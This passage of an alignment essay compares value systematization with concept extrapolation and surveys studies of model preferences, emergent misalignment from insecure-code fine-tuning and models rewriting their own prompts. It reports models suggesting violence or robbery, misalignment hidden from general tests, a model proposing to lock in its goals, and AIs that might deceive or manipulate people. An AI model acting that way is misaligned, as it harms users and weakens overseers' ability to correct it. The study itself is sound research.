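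Herd had hoped that goal preservation would help. An agent that realized its goals might change would try to lock them in, and if it did this early, it might lock in good ones. But a careful agent would first ask which of its goals were most important. Trying to protect its goals could therefore lead it to examine them and so change them.

Herd is quite unsure about all of this, and in September 2025 knew of no experiments that directly tested what happens when models reason about their goals. In one long conversation, Claude Opus 4.1 needed substantial prodding to examine its goals closely, but it suggested almost unprompted that its future self be prevented from reinterpreting them. This is weak evidence either way, since it comes from a single conversation with leading questions.

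### Goals that bargain

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* offers a different barrier, which depends on an agent having parts that can resist one another. It makes three assumptions:

- An agent's goals behave like smaller agents, or subagents, that understand their situation and look after their own interests.
- The agent also has a goal of systematizing its goals, and the others bargain with it.
- Outside incentives strengthen or weaken each side but don't dominate.

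Here the agent's values change over time, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. A goal that gained influence early can keep that influence even if other parts of the agent become much smarter, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what Ngo does. A squiggle maximizer is the extreme case, in which the goal of systematizing has unlimited bargaining power.

Ngo admits that each assumption is open to doubt. It is unclear whether a goal inside a network could understand its situation, and one critic thinks that even a single human mind fits the model poorly. It is also unclear why a later, wiser version of an agent would keep promises that an earlier one made in ignorance. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Keeping commitments also becomes easier as the agent gains resources.

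In 2025 Ngo, who had left OpenAI, began to look for a theory of agency that would apply equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries. He started from a standard result by the economist John Harsanyi. Under reasonable-seeming assumptions, if several expected-utility maximizers combine into one, it must maximize a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each extra cake is worth the same to them as the last. If they receive *a* and *b* cakes, the combined agent maximizes

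*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

If Alice's weight *w* is 0.6, she gets every cake, and if it is 0.4, Bob does. If it is exactly 0.5, the combined agent doesn't care who gets them, and a tiny bribe could decide it. The combined agent also can't prefer a coin toss to both definite outcomes, because the toss's expected utility is an average of theirs and can't exceed the higher one. Ngo prefers that the parties agree on a procedure that leaves each of them some control. For example, Alice could cut the cake and Bob could choose a piece, so that neither has to trust the other.

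One reader replied that if Alice and Bob really valued every cake equally, they could do better by agreeing to give all the cake to whoever turned out to be cheaper to supply. Each would then have an even chance of getting slightly more than twice as much as under an equal split. Ngo answered that this gives both of them a reason to lie about costs and the loser a reason to break the deal. Another reader argued that merging AIs would reject any arrangement if a different one were better for both, and that the remaining arrangements would produce an expected-utility maximizer. If so, a coalition may be only a stage on the way to a unified agent. But a unified agent can still have many values, like the square-root agent in the last section, which maximized a single total and bought equal amounts of three goods.

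Ngo proposes combining values by a vote in which subagents back their favorite options and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose honesty and comfort have equal shares when Marta's anxious copy asks whether the other has agreed. The assistant would tell the truth half the time and lie half the time. If both subagents prefer a tactful refusal to answer over that gamble, they can both vote for the refusal instead.

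*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead represents each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and treats the logarithm of an outcome's probability as the subagent's utility for that outcome. Taking a weighted sum of the utilities and converting it back into probabilities amounts to multiplying the subagents' probabilities, each raised to the power of that subagent's weight. In the invented example below, both subagents have a weight of one half.

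| | Tell the truth | Decline tactfully | Say a false "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty subagent | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Comfort subagent | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Combined agent | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The combined agent is most likely to decline, though neither subagent favored declining. An outcome gets a low combined probability if either subagent gives it a very low one, so each has something close to a veto. But the calculation takes the weights as given, and the barrier to collapse depends on whether honesty can keep its weight as the agent changes.

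### Robust and efficient agents

In slides he shared in February 2026, Ngo contrasted centralized agents, whose parts have little autonomy, with distributed agents, whose parts have more. He considers centralized agents more efficient and distributed agents more robust, meaning they perform well even in situations nobody predicted. He has not managed to define robustness formally. Ideally, in his view, a coalitional agent would be both efficient and robust.

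If the care assistant decides everything by estimated wellbeing, it avoids conflicts between values, but an error in the estimate affects every decision. Someone could also exploit it by tampering with the records it relies on. If honesty influences its decisions independently of wellbeing, the assistant may still refuse to lie when its estimates are badly wrong, but honesty will sometimes prevent a lie that really would have helped.

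Dai objected that agents with the same values coordinate more easily, because they have no reason to lie to each other. A group might reach shared values by bargaining, or copies of a single agent might outcompete more varied groups. Dai had earlier argued, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs could merge into a unified agent by combining their utility functions. A group of equals with the same values doesn't fit neatly under either of Ngo's headings, because nobody is in charge.

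Ngo replied that agents can share values without trusting each other. Two agents with identical values may not be sure that their values match, so each would rather control resources itself than hand them to the other. He thinks cooperation relies more on shared habits such as honesty, as in small towns where people leave goods out for sale with a box for the money. Dai thought self-interest was enough to explain the small-town example, since a thief who was seen would lose their reputation.

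Dai's objection seems strong as a prediction about competition between groups of AIs. But it gives the AIs in a group a reason to share values, and shared values need not be simple. A thousand copies of the care assistant could coordinate while all caring about honesty, pain, refusals and promises.

A coalition's rules can also become outdated. In *Ah Motiva 2*, the blogger tsvibt considers a value for making decisions through a parliament. This value doesn't favor any particular law or budget, so in principle it applies to questions nobody has thought of yet. But if a new technology or way of thinking that the parliament cannot understand gives power to people outside it, other values will take over. A rule giving each of the assistant's subagents one vote would have a similar problem if a subagent could copy itself. The coalition would need to extend its concept of a voter, just as the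 assistant had to extend its concept of a refusal.

Bargaining among an agent's goals can limit systematization as long as goals other than the dominant one keep enough power. It can also protect an extrapolating agent's values, but only if the agent extends the rules of the bargain to new situations too.

### Concepts that guide without being maximized

Goal preservation and bargaining are both meant to keep several values in place. Carlsmith's 2026 essay on human-like philosophy suggests how an agent could use those values without pushing any of them to an extreme. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, sees philosophy partly as a way to extend concepts from familiar cases to new ones, which AIs will often have to do.

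He suspects that there is often no single correct way to extend a concept. People asking whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, for example, can refine their moral concepts in different ways and reach different answers. They may still want an AI to refine those concepts as they would, simply because that way is theirs. Teaching an AI to do this might be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics. People also differ in how they reflect, so developers would have to decide whose way to teach.

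Carlsmith separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects a superintelligence to know how people would extend their concepts, but is more worried that it won't extend them that way. Weaker AIs may also lack the capability, which matters if people rely on them for safety research.

Yudkowsky and Carlsmith disagree about how accurate an AI's concepts must be. Yudkowsky has argued that people could not build even a paperclip maximizer on purpose, because the AI would search for things that met its definition of a paperclip but not theirs. If they told it to "ask us first", it would find odd cases of "ask" and "us" as well. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the optimization that an AI of a given capability actually applies to it. It also helps if the AI uses honesty to regulate its behavior without trying to be as honest as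 possible.

Suppose one in every 100,000 possible replies to Marta's anxious copy would mislead her without meeting the assistant's definition of a lie. If the assistant draws ten replies at random and picks a kind one, the chance that any of the ten is misleading is about 0.01 percent. If it draws a million, it will almost certainly find some misleading replies, about ten on average. If it then chooses the reply that comforts her most, it may well pick a misleading one. The assistant isn't maximizing honesty in either case, but in the second it is maximizing comfort and using honesty as a filter. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, in which an agent barred from one option looks for the nearest one still allowed.

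An AI doesn't need a sophisticated concept to recognize that people would object to the most obvious dangers, such as killing people or copying itself to another computer without permission. Manipulation is harder to recognize, because advanced AIs may predict people's reactions so well that almost any way of speaking to them amounts to a choice about what they will believe. People have not worked out which kinds of influence are acceptable, and an AI can't always settle the question by asking. It may know that the person will say yes to one wording and no to another, so choosing the wording raises the same question again. Carlsmith thinks that systematic manipulation of humanity by AIs would be an existential catastrophe, so a rough concept of manipulation may not be good enough.

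This barrier works only while the concept still guides the agent. An extrapolating assistant can tolerate some vagueness about what counts as a lie if it treats honesty as a limit on what it says and searches only among ordinary replies, but a systematizing assistant may stop treating honesty as a limit. Carlsmith notes that an AI committed to honesty could decide on reflection that the value was misguided or outweighed, and begin to deceive people. He therefore recommends letting AIs reflect, and perhaps modify themselves, in a safely contained setting where researchers can observe the results.

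## What tests on language models show about the two accounts

Carlsmith's proposal to let AIs reflect in a contained setting would test the two accounts directly. Most experiments on language models so far have measured things that are easier to test. Some check whether a model's choices form a consistent ranking, and whether the ranking stays the same when the wording changes. In others, researchers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples and measure how far its behavior changes. In one study, models rewrote their own instructions.

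### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", from a list of 500. They asked about each chosen pair in both orders, usually ten times, and then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. It gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts the probability that the model will choose *x* over *y*:

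P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average utility of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

The researchers compared models' capability by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The higher a model's score, the more accurately its utility function predicted choices that had not been used to fit it. The researchers also looked for circular preferences, the kind a money pump exploits. A model that answered at random would have them in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1 percent.

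The largest models also acted on these preferences to some extent. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which one of their strong preferences had reversed. An agent that protects its goals would also rate such futures lower, but these models only rated descriptions of them. Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show models actively resisting changes to their values. All the models dated from 2024 or earlier.

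### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 statements from the same collection. They turned each into a ladder of seven statements, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it. Each ladder varied only one property, such as the severity of a recession. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people checked them, and the researchers dropped any that GPT-5.5 did not order reliably.

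They then compared every rung with the same 30 other statements, asking about each pair 20 times. If a model chooses a mild recession over some other event in 12 of 20 trials, it should choose an even milder recession over that event at least 12 times. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per rung, and each model has 3,000 curves. The study's main score is the percentage of curves that never fall from one rung to the next. It averaged 59.5 percent across 16 model configurations and ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 percent.

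A curve has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them, even by one trial in 20, so a score of 59.5 percent does not mean that the models contradicted themselves in 40 percent of their choices. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, a fall at only about 8 percent of steps would produce that score. When the models chose directly between rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. They could recognize the order of the rungs, but did not always keep to it when they compared each rung with something else.

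Another weakness of the score is that a completely flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its average win rates hardly changed from one rung to the next. Only 58 percent of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Its score may therefore be high partly because it gave little weight to differences between rungs.

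Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without a period of reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano (smallest of its family) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest of its family) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
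| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning made more difference than size. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle model beat the largest in both columns. However, reasoning lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score by almost nine points. Reasoning is the closest thing to reflection in this study, but it lasts for a single answer and doesn't change the model's values.

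The two studies conflict less than readers might expect from their titles. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles among randomly chosen outcomes, most of which are probably far apart in a model's ranking. Ajayi and colleagues compared near neighbors, where a small inconsistency is enough to reverse the order. The results from Ajayi and colleagues still cast doubt on the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 model scored with reasoning.

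### Changing the words

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the prompts altered the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, renamed the options, and placed the questions after long records of software work. The fitted utilities stayed strongly correlated throughout.

The order of the options sometimes determined the choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The researchers interpret always picking the first option as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders made their utility functions more accurate, which supports this interpretation.

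Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, found much less stability in moral reasoning. They gave three small open models three versions of each moral question and asked them to reason within one school of ethics, such as utilitarianism. They then translated the answers into logical statements and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate varied from negligible to 78 percent across schools and scenarios. However, each scenario had only three pairs of answers, so a single contradiction could change its rate by a third. The versions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between answers may have been reasonable.

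*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on 21 trade-offs between seven moral principles, using examples about collateral damage from military attacks. It concluded that some models' choices lacked the structure needed to evaluate their moral competence.

Unstable answers make it harder to detect either kind of value change. If a model reverses its verdict because someone rephrased the question, a researcher who asks only once may mistake the reversal for a new value.

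### A consistent ranking of many values

Even a stable and consistent ranking would not show that a model had simplified its values. A model that consistently ranked the seven moral principles would still have all seven, just as the care assistant kept all its values when it gave them fixed weights.

A ranking can be consistent without following any principle. Suppose someone shuffles 500 outcomes and ranks them in the resulting order. Recording that ranking takes about 3,770 bits, because there are 500! possible orders and nothing shorter describes this one. A ranking of the same outcomes by how much suffering they involve might take only a few bits to record, for an agent that already has the concept of suffering. Both rankings would pass a test for cycles. Fitting Mazeika and colleagues' utility function would not distinguish them either, because the function has a separate average and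 variance for each of the 500 outcomes.

Some of their results suggest that the models make more distinctions than a simple moral principle would. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Valuing everyone's wellbeing equally would not require a separate exchange rate for each country. For many goods, the utility of having *N* units also fitted a curve of the form *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, so each extra unit added less than the last. Ngo's argument for squiggle maximizers assumed instead that every unit adds the same amount.

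One of the experiments bears on whether a model derives some values from others. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. They found that the larger the model, the more it rated a starting situation by its likely endings. The pattern disappeared when they made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by making hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. If all of a model's preferences derived from one ending, it would have a single final value. But a scenario with four situations cannot show how many final values 500 preferences derive from.

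### From insecure code to bad advice

Training can change a model's behavior much more broadly than developers intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to get money quickly. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6 percent of answers to a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

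In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got similar results by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment, although it gives a model only a score for each answer. The researchers took this as a sign that such misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

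A model could in principle learn to give bad car advice and change nothing else. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches general misalignment much more easily than this kind of narrow solution, by measures of efficiency and stability. To look for a way around this, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. None of these runs learned the advice equally well while staying much better aligned. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other methods might still find a narrow solution.

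It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment that came from training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery but traced most of it to differences in response length. Once length was corrected for, its models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training data.

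### Systematization, extrapolation or a new persona

Emergent misalignment resembles value systematization but differs from it in two ways. A model that learned one kind of harm, writing insecure code, goes on to do others, as if the first were a special case of a new value, "do harm". But the model's earlier values, such as honesty and concern for users, are not special cases of doing harm. The model also did not reflect on its values, since researchers trained it on bad answers.

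The harmful behavior does not seem to follow from one simple value either. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. The researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

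Bad extrapolation fits the results better in one respect. The training examples support at least two lessons, "write insecure code" and "be harmful", just as the CoinRun agent's training supported both "go right" and "get the coin". When the code is described as course material, the model has a third explanation for the examples, and the harm mostly goes away. Li and colleagues, who found that harm weakens with distance from the training data, also rewrote medical advice datasets as code, and code datasets as advice, without changing their content. This reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. If a model had adopted doing harm as a general value, its misalignment should depend less on the format of the training data.

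The fine-tuned model generalizes from its new examples but does not keep its old judgments on familiar cases. The careful extrapolation that Armstrong recommends would preserve those judgments.

A third explanation is that training brings out a persona the model had already learned from human writing. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) did something similar in four open models, inducing misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

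To locate persona-related activity in a model before any harmful training, Nadaf had it process identical text after telling it that the speaker was either reckless or cautious. Blocking this activity during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking an equally large random part of the model's activity had no effect. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn such advice without becoming broadly misaligned.

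Li and colleagues reject the idea that the whole model switches to an evil persona. When they instead told models to act out a persona, harm did not decline with distance from the training data. They also found that, in one model, the internal changes from training on medical advice and on insecure code pointed in largely unrelated directions. A persona could still be part of the explanation if different training data brought out different characters, or the same character to different degrees. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled, partly because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

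The evidence best supports a form of bad generalization in which learned personas probably play a part. It gives Ngo's account some indirect support, because it shows that training can favor a broad change over a narrow one that would fit the examples equally well. But a change can be easy for training to make without being simple to describe. For example, if a model has already learned a detailed villain persona, a small adjustment may bring it out, even though a full description of the villain's goals would be very long.

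### Models that rewrite their principles

Stroganov's study comes closest to testing reflection. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts. Each model had three runs with no assigned goal, three in which it tried to make itself happier, and three in which it tried to make itself better. The prompts did not consistently become simpler.

| Model | Runs in which it decided to stop, out of 9 | What typically happened to its prompts |
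|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | Short, with few revisions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | Short, and sometimes much shorter by the end |
| Grok-4 | 6 | Accumulated values when it tried to become better |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | Grew, in one case to 2,813 words |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | Replaced one persona with another |
| GPT-4o | 1 | Kept a similar length but changed much of the wording |

The most extreme case of shortening is Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt, which went from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The first version listed honesty, curiosity, authentic engagement and embracing uncertainty as core values. The model dropped embracing uncertainty, but most of what it cut was instructions for putting the values into practice. The final prompt still has about three values, and none of them explains the other two. In terms of the earlier example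 about numbers, the model mostly stated the same goal in fewer words.

In other runs, models lost values without replacing them with anything more general. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped wording about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty from an earlier version. But clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most of every model's runs, usually from the first version. When Stroganov asked five of the original models about their values directly, each model's answers were closer to its own final prompts than to the other models'. This suggests the models were mostly writing down tendencies they already had.

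### An experiment that could separate the accounts

None of these studies follows a model with known values through reflection and then tests what it still cares about for its own sake. Researchers could do this with a version of the care assistant:

1. Train a model on the four hospital values and record its verdicts on 200 ordinary cases. Ask again in different words to find out how often its verdicts change by chance.
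2. Measure its price for honesty. Offer it a choice between telling the truth and telling a lie that would leave everyone better off overall, counting any loss of trust. Increase the benefit until the model chooses the lie.
3. Give some copies of the model their past verdicts and time to examine their values. Let them change whatever they like, without mentioning simplicity or consistency. Have other copies spend the same time on medical problems that raise no ethical questions.
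4. Let every copy keep its conclusions in memory, then repeat the first two tests. Include tasks in which the model has to act, in case its conduct differs from its answers.
5. Present new cases, such as Marta's two copies, in which a familiar concept has several possible readings.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes algorithms that run on language models, are related to reflective equilibrium, and might provide a method for the third step. The paper links this kind of process to greater accuracy and truthfulness, which is a separate matter from whether a model ends up with fewer values.

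If the model reflects in the way one of the accounts describes, the results should differ as follows.

| Measurement after reflection | Value systematization | Concept extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ordinary cases | Reverses those that conflict with its new principle | Keeps nearly all of them |
| Price for honesty | Falls to almost nothing if the new principle is wellbeing | Stays about the same |
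| Separate values needed to predict its choices | Fewer than before | About as many as before |
| Marta's copies | Applies the new principle | Uses clear cases to choose a reading of "refusal" |

Suppose rephrasing the questions changes 5 percent of the model's verdicts, or about 10 in 200 cases. Adopting the wellbeing principle would reverse about 30, mostly in cases where wellbeing conflicts with another value. If the model previously lied only for a benefit of at least 3 points, a systematizing copy might now lie for 0.1, while an extrapolating copy would still require about 3.

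The model might settle on a principle other than wellbeing, and it could then take a larger gain in wellbeing to make the model give up honesty. The number of values needed to predict its choices is therefore a more general measure. Researchers could fit two formulas to half of the model's choices, one with a single principle and one with all four values, and see which better predicts the other half. They would have to try many candidate principles, because the four-value formula might predict better only because they hadn't tried the right principle.

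They should also include a group of copies instructed to find one simple principle and follow it. If the measurements did not detect a change even in that group, a negative result in the other groups would mean little. A positive result might only mean that the model had copied the habits of philosophers. Comparing models trained on different amounts of moral philosophy would help separate imitation from a more general tendency.

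Finally, a model that adopted one principle might still apply it only on the ward, or stop once everyone there was comfortable. To test this, researchers could give it a growing budget after it had met every patient's needs. A model with a broad goal might look for people to help elsewhere, and one that maximized wellbeing would keep spending as long as it could find more improvements to make.
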